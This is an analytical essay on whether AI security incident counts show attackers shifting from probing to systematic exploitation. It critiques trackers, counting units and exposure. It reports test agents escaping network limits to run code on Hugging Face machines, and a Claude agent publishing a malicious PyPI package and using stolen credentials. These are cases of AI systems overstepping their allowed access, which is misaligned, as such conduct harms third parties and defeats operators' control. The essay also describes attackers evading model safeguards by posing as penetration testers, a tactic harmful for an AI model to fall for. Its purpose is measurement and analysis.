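# Are AI Security Incidents Rising, and Can Incident Counts Show a Shift from Probing to Systematic Exploitation?

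## What is being claimed, and what would make it true?

AI security incidents are breaches of AI systems, or of the accounts, data and programs that an intruder can reach through them. Many of the systems at risk are AI workflows, software in which an AI model reads input (an email, a web page, a support ticket) and its output triggers further steps, such as calling a database or another program. An intruder who controls what the model reads, or who takes over the software around it, may be able to control those steps too. Security companies, volunteer projects and public agencies keep lists of these incidents, and in 2026 two of them concluded that attackers had changed their behaviour.

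PointGuard AI, which sells security software for AI systems, reported more frequent and more damaging failures in its review of January 2026 than in preceding months. The company took the increase as a sign that attackers "are pivoting from curiosity-level experimentation to systematic exploitation" of AI workflows.

The generative-AI branch of OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which is best known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses, reached a similar view. Its periodic round-up of notable cases, posted on 14 April (OWASP, 2026), covers 1 January to 11 April. According to Claw Times, a small news site that reproduces the key sentence, the round-up documents eight incidents and finds a "clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". The trade publication SC Media took the round-up the same way, using nearly the same phrase in *AI-driven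 attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*.

Both organisations have an interest in the answer. PointGuard AI sells protection against the attacks it describes. OWASP gives its work away, but in March 2026 it welcomed eight new sponsors, several of them security vendors, and said their money helps to sustain its research (OWASP, 2026). So it is worth separating what each organisation counted from what it concluded.

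### The seven January items

PointGuard AI's review gives no total for January or any earlier month. It lists seven "key examples" that scored 7.0 or more on the AI Security Severity Index (AISSI), the company's own 0 to 10 scale. Some have a number in CVE, the public numbering system for known software flaws. Several involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data.

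| Item | AISSI | What the company describes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow "BodySnatcher" (CVE-2025-12420) | 8.7 | A flaw that lets an outsider take actions without logging in | Flaw |
| Microsoft Copilot "Reprompt" | 8.3 | A way to hijack sessions and extract data through prompt text in a web link | Technique |
| Clawdbot | 8.1 | MCP endpoints with no login, which left agents open to takeover | Exposure |
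| Typebot (CVE-2025-65098) | 7.6 | Theft of credentials and API keys through the bot preview | Flaw |
| Chainlit | 7.3 | Several flaws that open up files and let outsiders send requests from the server | Flaws |
| Anthropic's MCP Git server | 7.2 | Flaws that allow unauthorised access and code execution | Flaws |
| 5ire (CVE-2026-22792) | 7.2 | Unsafe display of content in an MCP client, which can lead to code execution | Flaw |

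None of the seven descriptions names a victim, an attacker or the date of an attack. Two come closest to describing one. The Clawdbot item concerns agents that were actually exposed to strangers, though the company doesn't mention anyone accessing them. On Typebot, a later line in the review refers to mechanisms in bot previews that "stole API keys and tokens". Read literally, this reports a theft, but it doesn't say whose keys were stolen. The descriptions provide no evidence that attackers used these flaws, but they don't show that attackers ignored them either, because a one-line summary can leave out an attack that took place.

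The year in a CVE number marks when someone reserved or published the number. Two of the three numbers in the list begin with 2025, so someone had reserved or published them before January 2026.

The company has continued this practice. The September 2026 entries in PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* include a missing-login flaw in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry that received the maximum score of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale of technical severity. Microsoft fixed it, and customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw was serious and belongs in a tracker of flaws, but it is an "incident" only in a loose sense.

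More January entries in such a list mean that people published more flaws. They indicate more attacks only if somebody used those flaws, and a change in attackers' purpose only if the new attacks also differ in kind from the old ones. PointGuard AI's seven examples are evidence only about publication. The company also says that use of MCP was surging, which could explain the increase, because a fast-growing standard attracts researchers looking for flaws, whatever attackers are doing.

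Published flaws and exploited flaws can grow at different rates. OODA Loop's *Hackers ‘Learn in Real Time’ As Agentic AI Drives 36% Uptick* reports Beazley Security's figures for the second quarter of 2026, which cover software in general and not only AI. Newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose 36% on the previous quarter, while vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed as exploited and added to its KEV catalogue rose 10%. Using disclosures as a stand-in for attacks that quarter would have overstated the growth by more than a factor of three.

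### OWASP's stronger evidence and weaker claim

The eight cases in OWASP's first-quarter round-up are a better guide to what attackers do, because some of them involve real attackers. Going by the summaries in Claw Times, four do:

- intrusions into Mexican government agencies with the help of AI models
- malware lures that followed a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent
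- a breach of the data vendor Mercor through LiteLLM, an AI gateway (software that routes requests to several model providers and holds their access keys)
- active exploitation of a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows

Two of the other cases involved no hostile outsider. An agent running in OpenClaw deleted the contents of users' inboxes, and an internal agent at Meta exposed data through a failure of privileges or configuration. The remaining two, GrafanaGhost and the "Double Agent" problem in Google's Vertex AI, look like research findings. Claw Times writes that somebody exploited Vertex AI, but SC Media describes researchers who found that an agent with too many permissions "could" abuse them. The round-up contains five attacks by Claw Times's wording and four by SC Media's.

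OWASP's contrast also differs from PointGuard AI's, which concerns what attackers in general are trying to do. OWASP's concerns whether a risk is still theoretical, and a single real attack is enough to change that. OWASP's sentence, as Claw Times quotes it, also refers to "attackers and system failures" increasingly hitting agent identities and supply chains, and system failures have no purpose that could change.

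Even the weaker claim has trouble with its date. The earlier round-up in which OWASP covered March to June 2025 already included a case from Hong Kong in which scammers used cloned voices to get past banks' voice checks and moved about $25 million. If that entry is right, real exploitation for money was under way at least nine months before the quarter in which OWASP located the transition. (The same list has research findings in it, which OWASP says openly.)

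The round-ups don't work as a count either, because their editors pick out notable cases. OWASP describes the first-quarter 2026 edition as "not designed to be an exhaustive report". The edition for March to June 2025 has fourteen entries, the first-quarter 2026 edition has eight, and the next has "six selected cases", according to OWASP's listing. The periods also differ in length and sometimes overlap, since the first-quarter 2026 edition runs to 11 April and the second-quarter edition starts on 1 April. The drop from fourteen entries to six is therefore not evidence that attacks fell by more than half.

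A separate OWASP report, on the security of AI agents, makes a similar before-and-after comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition catalogues CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports. Breach reports are evidence of attacks, but CVEs and advisories are evidence only that someone found a flaw and the maker acknowledged it. The workflow tool n8n has the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, but these counts may reflect how diligently the makers publish as much as how often anyone attacks their tools.

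### Four claims in one sentence

PointGuard AI's sentence and the paragraph around it contain four claims: that there are more events, that they are worse, that a larger share of attacks is purposeful (made for gain, intelligence or damage), and that this last change happened at a particular time. To see how these claims differ, suppose that observers record 100 attacks on AI systems in one quarter, of which 30 are purposeful and 70 are by people trying things out.

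If the total then doubles to 200, with 60 purposeful attacks, defenders have twice as much to deal with and victims lose roughly twice as much. But the purposeful share is still 30%, so there has been no shift from probing to systematic exploitation.

The total and the share could also both stay fixed while companies connect their agents to payroll and customer records. The same 30 attacks would then do more damage because the victims had changed their systems.

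The share of attacks that are purposeful can rise while the total number of attacks falls. If the next quarter brings 80 attacks and 40 are purposeful, the share will have risen from 30% to 50%. PointGuard AI describes this shift, but it would look like an improvement on a chart of monthly incidents.

Whether a shift occurred is a separate question from when it occurred. If the share of incidents involving systematic exploitation rises gradually from 10% to 50% over three years, the shift is large but has no specific date. Incident counts can also jump on a specific date without changing that share. For example, when someone publishes a working exploit for a popular tool, curious people and criminals may both start using it within days, in their usual proportions.

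The sentence is therefore true as worded only if the purposeful share of events rose at or near January 2026. An increase in the number or severity of events would matter a great deal to anyone running these systems, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that conclusion.

### What the lists are counting

Part of the difficulty is that "incident" gets used for at least four different things. The Flowise case can serve to separate them.

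A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. For example, CVE-2025-59528 is a flaw in how Flowise handles its "CustomMCP" settings that lets an outsider run code on the server. An attempt is one recorded hostile or unexplained contact with a system, successful or not. If a stranger sends a malicious setting to a company's Flowise server, that is an attempt, even if the company has already patched the flaw and nothing happens. If the server runs the stranger's code, the company has had an AI security incident in the strict sense, meaning a breach. If the same stranger or set of tools tries five hundred Flowise servers over two weeks and gets into twenty, the five hundred attempts and twenty incidents make up one campaign.

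So the same fortnight yields a count of 1, 500, 20 or 1, depending on the unit. The same problem arises with real cases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a Spanish-speaking actor tracked as SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six government entities in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The industrial-security firm Dragos, which tracks the activity under another name, also reports a failed attempt at a municipal water and drainage utility in January. Together, these reports describe one campaign, six breaches and at least seven attempts (surely far more, since first attempts rarely succeed). OWASP's round-up lists it all as a single entry. Switching from counting campaigns to counting victims would produce a sixfold increase even though nothing had changed, and whoever keeps the list would also have to decide how many of the breaches to count in 2025.

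The range of possible counts is even wider for software supply chain attacks. In March 2026, attackers uploaded a backdoored version of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. It stayed up for three hours, and Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. The attack is one event if we count campaigns and tens of thousands if we count downloads, although a download isn't a breach, and automated build systems often fetch the same package many times.

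One of the most prominent sources, OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for applications that use language models, has the loosest usage of "incident". The 2026 edition gave data a 25% weight and a vote of practitioners the rest. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes the data as 6,639 "real incidents" from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Entries in a vulnerability database are flaws, whether or not there was a victim. The harms also extend beyond security. Misinformation, meaning wrong or misleading output that people or programs rely on, ranked near the top of that record and can occur without an attacker.

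### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and agents acting alone

A second confusion is between attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI. In the first kind, the attacker targets the model, the agent or the software around it, as in the Flowise and LiteLLM cases. In the second, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target can be anything. The attackers in the Mexican intrusions, for example, used AI models to speed up their reconnaissance and write exploits, but they broke into government computers, from which they stole about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The Hong Kong voice scam is also of the second kind.

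AI agents also break into systems without any hostile person telling them to, and these cases became prominent during 2026. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced in partnership with OWASP, presents three lead cases from the third-quarter round-up, two of which involve agents under test. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their network restrictions and ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 encountered setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent package, and published a malicious package to PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's infrastructure.

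Both were actual breaches, and it would be odd to leave them off a list of AI security incidents. But they can't be evidence that attackers have lost interest in experimenting. A quarterly total that includes them could rise steeply even if human attackers did nothing new that quarter.

Some events are hard to classify. The third lead case was a pair of self-spreading worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, which got into hundreds of software packages in May and June. The worms used AI coding assistants' configuration files to keep malicious code running on developers' machines. The developers were the target, and their AI tools were one way in. It seems fair to count this as partly an attack on AI systems, as long as whoever keeps the list treats similar cases the same way.

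### Telling probing from exploitation

Probing is contact meant to learn whether a system exists or a technique works, with no attempt to profit from it or do harm. Systematic exploitation is the repeated, organised use of working techniques against many targets for gain, intelligence or damage. Some incidents are neither, such as a one-off theft of a set of keys from an open server that someone found by chance.

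Probing and exploitation can also be stages of the same attack. Meiri (2026), writing for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI, says in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map a system's logic, its tools and the limits of its safeguards before they exploit it. If so, some of what looks like curiosity is preparation for a later attack, and an analyst who classifies each contact separately will overstate how much idle experimentation there is.

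Server logs record what visitors did, but analysts have to infer why. Five markers help because each is more likely to appear under systematic exploitation than under probing. Each can also have an innocent explanation, usually that the visitor is a security researcher or a bug-bounty hunter (someone who looks for flaws to earn rewards from companies).

1. Tools written for the target's internals. A generic scanner sends the same requests to every web server it finds. Malware that knows where Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor keep their configuration files, as the worms of May and June did, is the work of people who studied those products and expected to meet them again. A researcher who writes a demonstration exploit to send to the manufacturer has studied the product just as closely, and the code may be nearly identical.

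2. Repeated infrastructure. The same addresses, servers or malicious files recur across many victims, which suggests one organised operation. Security companies that survey the whole internet do this as well, and so does a bounty hunter who runs one script from one rented server against every company in a bounty programme. They may well leave a clearer trail than a careful criminal, who has reason to keep changing addresses.

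3. Monetisation. This covers ransom demands, theft of money and LLMjacking, which is the use or resale of someone else's access to a language model without permission. It is probably the hardest marker to produce innocently. Still, a bounty hunter who runs a few prompts on an unprotected model to prove that it is open leaves charges on the owner's bill, and in the first few minutes those look the same as a thief's. The marker also misses spies, who have no need to sell anything.

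4. Speed from disclosure to use. If attempts against real servers begin within hours of a flaw's publication, somebody was probably watching for new flaws with the machinery ready. Bounty hunters hurry too, because programmes generally pay only the first person to report a problem, and survey companies want to know at once how many servers remain unpatched.

5. Action after entry. An intruder who copies credentials, installs a way back in and moves on to other machines has gone well past testing. Here the doubles can go surprisingly far. On 30 June 2025, by OWASP's account, security researchers guessed the password "123456" and gained administrator access to McDonald's hiring chatbot, which held the details of up to 64 million job applicants. The log of that visit would match a thief's up to the moment when the thief copied the data. Earlier that year the security firm Wiz found a database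 of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone, with more than a million records in it, and told the company, which closed it within an hour. OWASP's list has both cases under the heading of "breach".

Attackers also imitate testers. The Hacker News reports that the attackers in Mexico got past the AI models' safety controls by presenting their requests as authorised penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems to find weaknesses. Anyone at the AI companies who read those conversations would have seen the ordinary vocabulary of a security consultant.

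## Are recorded AI security incidents becoming more frequent?

Several public series count AI incidents, and the best-known ones have gone up, but none is a running count of breaches of AI systems. The best-known series cover every kind of harm from AI, from wrongful arrests to fake videos of politicians. A large OWASP collection of "LLM-security incidents" consists almost entirely of software flaws.

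The EU, California and, from 2027, New York require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these rules requires the reports to be made public. In April 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit, opened a site where companies can report malicious acts such as model tampering. It takes those reports in confidence, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The public record therefore consists of what editors, volunteers and news-reading software have collected.

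### The broad databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains from news coverage and submissions. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system was involved in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment, even if there was no attack. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, mention a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that caused a "flash crash".

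Its yearly totals usually reach the press through Stanford University's AI Index. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives 149 for 2023. The total therefore grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, a high rate but not a rising one. These figures end in December 2025, just before the month in which PointGuard AI saw attackers change their behavior.

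These totals can still change because the AIID keeps updating past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Part of the rise also comes from journalists paying more attention, as the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, told TIME in Booth (2026), *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*.

The unit of counting also matters here. In March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 news reports on 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk and colleagues, so counting reports would have given a total four times as high. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two conversations, while the 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025, because a few of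 them summarized whole groups of users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose by a factor of at least five thousand.

The other large series comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gathers news stories, largely by machine, and groups stories about the same event. AIM counts an incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to a harm on a set list. It separately lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

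ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that AIM's monthly count reached 435 in January 2026, against a six-month moving average of 326. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* says the OECD's figures show "a similar pattern" to the AIID's. But an Anti-Corruption Report article, online by August 2025, put AIM's average for that year at approximately 330 a month. If that figure is right, the average barely changed between the first part of 2025 and the following winter. If the six-month window ended in January, the other five months averaged only about 304.

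This doesn't contradict the AIID's growth from 2024 to 2025, since the increase may have come early. But it does mean that the 435 was a peak, so it is a poor choice for the latest point in a rising trend. One scandal may have contributed to the peak. Booth reports that an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in late December let users make sexualised images of real women and minors, which led two governments to block it. That story would have been widely covered in January, but it isn't evidence about security.

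### How much of the rise is about security?

Researchers at MIT use a language model to classify the incidents in the AIID's reports under a taxonomy of risks. One category, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", comes close to attacks on AI. A different category covers cyberattacks that people carry out with AI.

The AI Incident Database displays MIT labels for 988 incidents from all years, of which 76 (7.7%) fall under "Privacy & Security". The share involving attacks is at most 7.7%, because the category also includes systems that leak personal data with no attacker involved. If the category's share were the same each year, it would have included about 18 incidents in 2024 and 28 in 2025. A difference of ten incidents is weak evidence for any claim about attackers, and the share may not have stayed the same. The MIT group's written findings don't give a yearly number for security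 attacks, although users can filter its interactive chart by category.

The well-known rise from 149 to 362 is mostly made up of incidents other than attacks on AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of incidents in the full dataset, and 57% of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that group, 329 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Across all the incidents, the most common type of AI system is one that makes deepfake video. The Repository adds that hardly any of the malicious incidents of recent years are cyberattacks.

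The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the proportion of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This can't show whether people who attack AI systems have become more purposeful, because the measure compares deliberate harm with accidents such as a biased algorithm or a crashed car, and much of the deliberate harm is fraud. The group calls its trends "indicative", since a language model assigned the labels and the underlying reports are voluntary.

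The size of the security share also depends on the news collection. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents from the news that uses the same category names, puts 9.1% of its incidents under security vulnerabilities and attacks and another 5.9% under privacy, together about twice the AIID's share. It also puts 18.2% under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, a category that is nearly empty in MIT's data. The two datasets may cover different stories, or their classifiers may apply the categories differently. Either way, a difference between a percentage from one and a later percentage from the other is not evidence of a trend.

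Two smaller lists that focus more on security show different trends. The analyst firm AIMultiple's catalogue of AI agent incidents lists 104 for 2025, of which 47 are "security exploits", and 33 for January to May 2026, of which 23 are exploits. The exploits' share rose from 45% to 70%, mostly because safety failures with no attacker fell from more than four a month to fewer than two. Exploits rose only from 3.9 to 4.6 a month, a difference well within chance for such small numbers, so the larger share is weak evidence of the shift that the claim describes. The firm also seems to count code-execution flaws as exploits, whether or not anyone used them.

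The second list is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which takes contributions from volunteers. Krawczyk and colleagues found ten public reports on its site: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. The decline is more likely due to volunteers sending fewer reports than to the problem shrinking.

All of these series start from low counts. In December 2024, *Position* (2024), which proposes a standard way to report AI security incidents, observed that such incidents "seem not to occur widely". When only a handful of cases become public in a year, a few more can double the total.

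### The 7,714 "incidents" behind OWASP's list

OWASP's corpus for its 2026 Top 10 has plenty of the security material that may be too scarce in the AIID. Two of the project's leaders, Lambros and Wilson (2026), describe the corpus in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which they present as their own exploratory work and not as an OWASP position. The corpus holds 7,714 records, 6,639 of which have a usable label.

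Of the labelled records, 6,297 come from CVE, GitHub's advisory database and OSV, which are public databases of software vulnerabilities. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a hand-picked list that, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), includes controversies as well as incidents. So about 95% of the records counted as incidents are advisories and patch notes, and growth in the corpus would mainly reflect more published flaws.

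Many of the records may not concern language models. Lambros and Wilson found that 2,394 of them, more than a third, fit none of the twenty risk categories. The harm database contributed only 342 records in total, so at least 2,052 of these must come from the vulnerability databases. Their search presumably picked those up because the text contains a phrase like "machine learning". Their description of the 2,394 records as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as biased hiring tools and mistaken facial recognition, therefore can't be true of most of them.

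The same arithmetic applies to the 863 records of "weaponised LLM abuse". The paper attributes the number to disinformation and deepfakes, but at least 521 of these records must be software advisories. The language models used for labelling probably labelled many ordinary bugs as weaponised abuse.

Lambros and Wilson used the corpus to rank the risks, then compared the ranking with a vote by about 29 practitioners. They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. A kappa of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the evidence is compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and moderate agreement.

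Prompt injection, the technique of planting text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, came first in the practitioners' vote but twelfth in the incident data, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. The flaws in MCP tools that feature heavily in PointGuard AI's January review came seventh in the vote and sixteenth in the data.

Prompt injection attacks may be missing from the data because vulnerability databases are organised around products with version numbers and patches. When a stranger talks a company's in-house support assistant into revealing a customer's order history, there is often no product to patch and nobody applies for a CVE number, so such attacks could become ten times as common without adding a record. Lambros and Wilson suggest instead that defences against prompt injection mostly hold, so that the data contains only "the successes that got through",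 but the data consists mainly of published flaws rather than successful attacks.

The low kappa doesn't prove the practitioners right, since they may have voted for what they had been reading about. Part of the disagreement is also measurement error. The models' prompt injection labels were correct 93% of the time, but their labels for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (the numerical form in which AI systems store text for searching) were correct only 13% of the time. One person, who is also an author of the ranking, checked 1,200 records by hand and overruled the models on 553 of them. These figures all come from the ranking's own authors. A corpus with this much noise can barely rank risks at one moment, and a comparison between years would need it to be equally noisy in both.

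### PointGuard AI's tracker, entry by entry

PointGuard AI's tracker is small enough to read in full. In October 2026 its public page showed the newest 100 entries, with report dates from 28 January to 30 September. PointGuard AI (2026) said in its January review that the tracker covers "real-world AI security failures and attacks". Each entry has a one-line summary and a short note on impact, which are usually enough to tell what sort of event it was.

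An entry counts as a hostile attack if its text reports that someone used a technique with hostile intent against real systems or people. It counts as an accident if real data or systems were harmed or exposed to outsiders and the text mentions no attacker. It counts as a laboratory's own agent if an AI developer's agent got into someone else's systems. Everything else counts as a flaw or research, including cases where researchers broke into a live system to prove that they could.

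| Month reported (2026) | Entries | Flaw or research | Hostile attack | Accident | Laboratory's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January (only the last entry shown) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| February | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| March | 17 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| April | 18 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| May | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| July | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| August | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
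| September | 13 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 15 | 8 | 6 |

Fifteen of the 100 entries are hostile attacks. In one, attackers took over up to 20,225 Instagram accounts through Meta's account-recovery chatbot. In another, a fake add-on for OpenAI's Codex stole developers' login tokens for a month.

Another reader might count 13 or 17 hostile attacks instead of 15. The lower count leaves out two February entries. In one, Google blocked an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts, which was hostile, though it is hard to name a victim. In the other, somebody wrote malware with a language model and used it against ordinary servers, which is an attack with AI and not on it. The higher count adds two cases. Strangers began scanning for a flaw in the agent framework PraisonAI within four hours of its disclosure, and researchers with an AI agent got access to 46.5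 million chat messages at the consultancy McKinsey. With any of these counts, at least four in five entries are something other than a hostile attack.

A naive analysis would compare the tracker's 55 entries from February to April with its 23 from May to July. If entries arrive independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson model), the variance of each total is roughly the total itself, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(55 + 23), or about 8.8. The difference is 32, so z = 32 / 8.8 ≈ 3.6. Under this model, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand.

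The model is too simple, since the company adds entries in batches (four carry the date 1 April) and the two periods were chosen after looking at the data. Still, the drop almost certainly reflects some real change. If a busy January were enough to show a wave of attacks, this drop would be enough to show that attacks on AI fell by more than half in the late spring of 2026.

Incidents almost certainly didn't become less frequent, even though the table has 32 fewer entries. Entries for flaws and research fell from 39 to 18, which accounts for 21 of the 32. But disclosures of flaws across all software rose by 36% in the second quarter, according to Beazley Security figures reported by OODA Loop. The table also lists no hostile attack in May, and none of its 100 entries names the Mini Shai-Hulud or Miasma worms, which were spreading in May and June. PointGuard AI's staff chose to write up fewer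 items. Their reasons are unknown, but they may have raised their standards or had other work to do.

The number of hostile entries fell from ten to four, a difference that chance could easily produce, and their share of all entries went from 18% to 17%. Some of the ten also overlap. The poisoned LiteLLM package has an entry on 27 March, the resulting breach at Mercor has another on 9 April, and a 1 April entry about malware in "a widely used AI dependency" is probably about LiteLLM too.

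The same page can also be read as showing a surge, because the total rises from six in July to 13 in September. Four of September's entries concern AI companies' own agents, and one of those four is about Gemini getting into three companies' systems in May.

### Asking organisations directly

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because a company can report an attack that never reached a journalist, but they introduce others. Wanyoike (2025), in *AI-related types of incidents reported by organizations in the past two years*, summarises a survey from the 2025 AI Index in which 56% reported adversarial attacks and 55% privacy violations. The newspaper's summary omits which organisations these percentages are based on. The 56% could refer to all organisations in the survey, which would mean most had their AI attacked, or only to those that had some AI incident. If one in ten had an incident,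 the first figure would still be 56% of all organisations, but the second would be under 6%.

Survey results can also differ because of who answers, even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose that every AI system has a 2% chance of a security incident in a given year. A company with one system then has a 2% chance of having an incident to report, while a company with fifty has a 64% chance if the incidents are independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A survey of large technology companies would therefore give very different results from a survey of small companies, although the risk to each system is identical. For the same reason, the share of companies reporting an incident will rise as they adopt more AI, even if attackers do nothing new. More companies will also report an incident if the survey asks about the past two years instead of the past one.

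Some security companies count victims themselves instead of relying on surveys. Williams and Scurrell cite CrowdStrike, which sells security software and reported that attackers had put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. This count is better evidence than a survey would be that such prompts reach systems in daily use. But it is a minimum, because it includes only the cases CrowdStrike saw. There is also no figure for how many organisations CrowdStrike could observe, and a single year can't show a trend.

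In any case, many organisations wouldn't know whether they had had an incident. Williams and Scurrell also cite a 2025 survey by the research firm Gradient Flow in which fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they used. A small firm that has never checked its chatbot's logs could honestly report no incidents even if it had had one.

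## Why can a count rise when attacks do not?

For any list of attacks on AI systems, the total for a given period is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × attacks per unit of exposure × recording probability

Exposure is the amount of AI deployment that someone could have attacked in the period, such as the number of agents with access to company data. The recording probability is the chance that an attack ends up on the list. Attackers mainly affect the middle factor, but it also depends partly on defenders, because a list of breaches leaves out failed attacks. If companies secure their agents badly, breaches per agent will rise even if attackers try no harder.

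The AI Index totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 can serve as an example, if we pretend that all of them were attacks on AI systems. (Few were.) The total grew by a factor of 1.55, so the growth factors of the three quantities must multiply to 1.55. Here are three ways in which that could happen:

| Exposure | Recording probability | Attacks per unit of exposure | Number of attacks |
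|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | ×1.25 | ×0.62 (down 38%) | ×1.24 |
| ×1.2 | unchanged | ×1.29 (up 29%) | ×1.55 |
| unchanged | ×1.55 | unchanged | unchanged |

The numbers in the first two columns are invented. In the first row, the average system became much safer, although attackers carried out 24% more attacks in total. In the last row, attackers carried out the same number of attacks as the year before, but the people who keep the list found more of them. The published totals fit all three rows equally well, so choosing between them requires separate evidence about exposure and recording.

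### How fast is exposure growing?

Self-driving cars show what good evidence on exposure can do. Companies have to report certain crashes to the US road-safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues compare those reports with the distance driven. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, a factor of 1.9. Over the same period the cars' annual mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, a factor of 3.3, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. Someone who had only the crash reports could easily have concluded that the cars were becoming more dangerous. (The mileage for 2025 is partly an extrapolation from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, announced.)

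There is no direct measure of how much AI workflows are used. The closest public figures cover spending and users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance. According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. If growth was steady within each year, the average number of weekly users rose from 220 million in 2024 to 575 million in 2025, a factor of 2.6.

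If the recording probability stayed constant, the user figures would imply that the attack rate in the example fell by about 40%, and the spending figures would imply that it fell by more than 60%. But user counts and spending are both poor measures of what attackers can reach. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe raises the user count but adds little that attackers would want to steal, and spending rises when the same customers run longer jobs. Better measures would be the number of agents with access to tools, MCP servers that strangers can contact, or AI gateways that hold other companies' keys. These may well have grown faster than the number of users, since they started from a lower base.

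Dividing by exposure is also a problem when the harm is deliberate. More miles driven tend to produce more crashes because every mile carries some risk, but more targets don't automatically produce more attackers. If the number of exposed servers doubles while the same hundred criminals work the same hours, attacks per server halve. However, a larger pool of targets may attract people who previously thought it wasn't worth the effort. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes risk builds up passively with use, whereas "attackers declare nothing". An operator can use the rate per system to judge how worried to be, but the total number of attacks is probably a better guide to how much attackers are doing.

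### Six filters between an attack and a list

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The probability of reaching the database is the product of the probabilities of passing each filter, so small changes compound. If each filter lets through 70% of the events that reach it, about 12% of all events enter the database. If each lets through 80%, about 26% do, and the count more than doubles with no change in the number of attacks.

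An attack can be counted only if somebody notices it. People discovered the poisoned LiteLLM package because its code made their computers unstable, according to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Cloud Secrets*. If the code had run smoothly, the attack might have gone unnoticed for weeks instead of three hours. Detection has probably improved as more companies buy tools to monitor their AI systems, though the 2025 surveys suggest it started from a low level.

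The event must then pass the attribution filter, which means someone has to recognise that it involves AI. PointGuard AI reports that in April 2026 an intruder took over a Context AI employee's login and used an "Allow All" permission to get into the web-hosting company Vercel, and that customers' credentials then went on sale for $2 million. The tracker includes the case because the permission belonged to an AI tool. A few years ago, an analyst might have filed the same events under stolen passwords. Now that people are looking for AI incidents, more events probably pass this filter.

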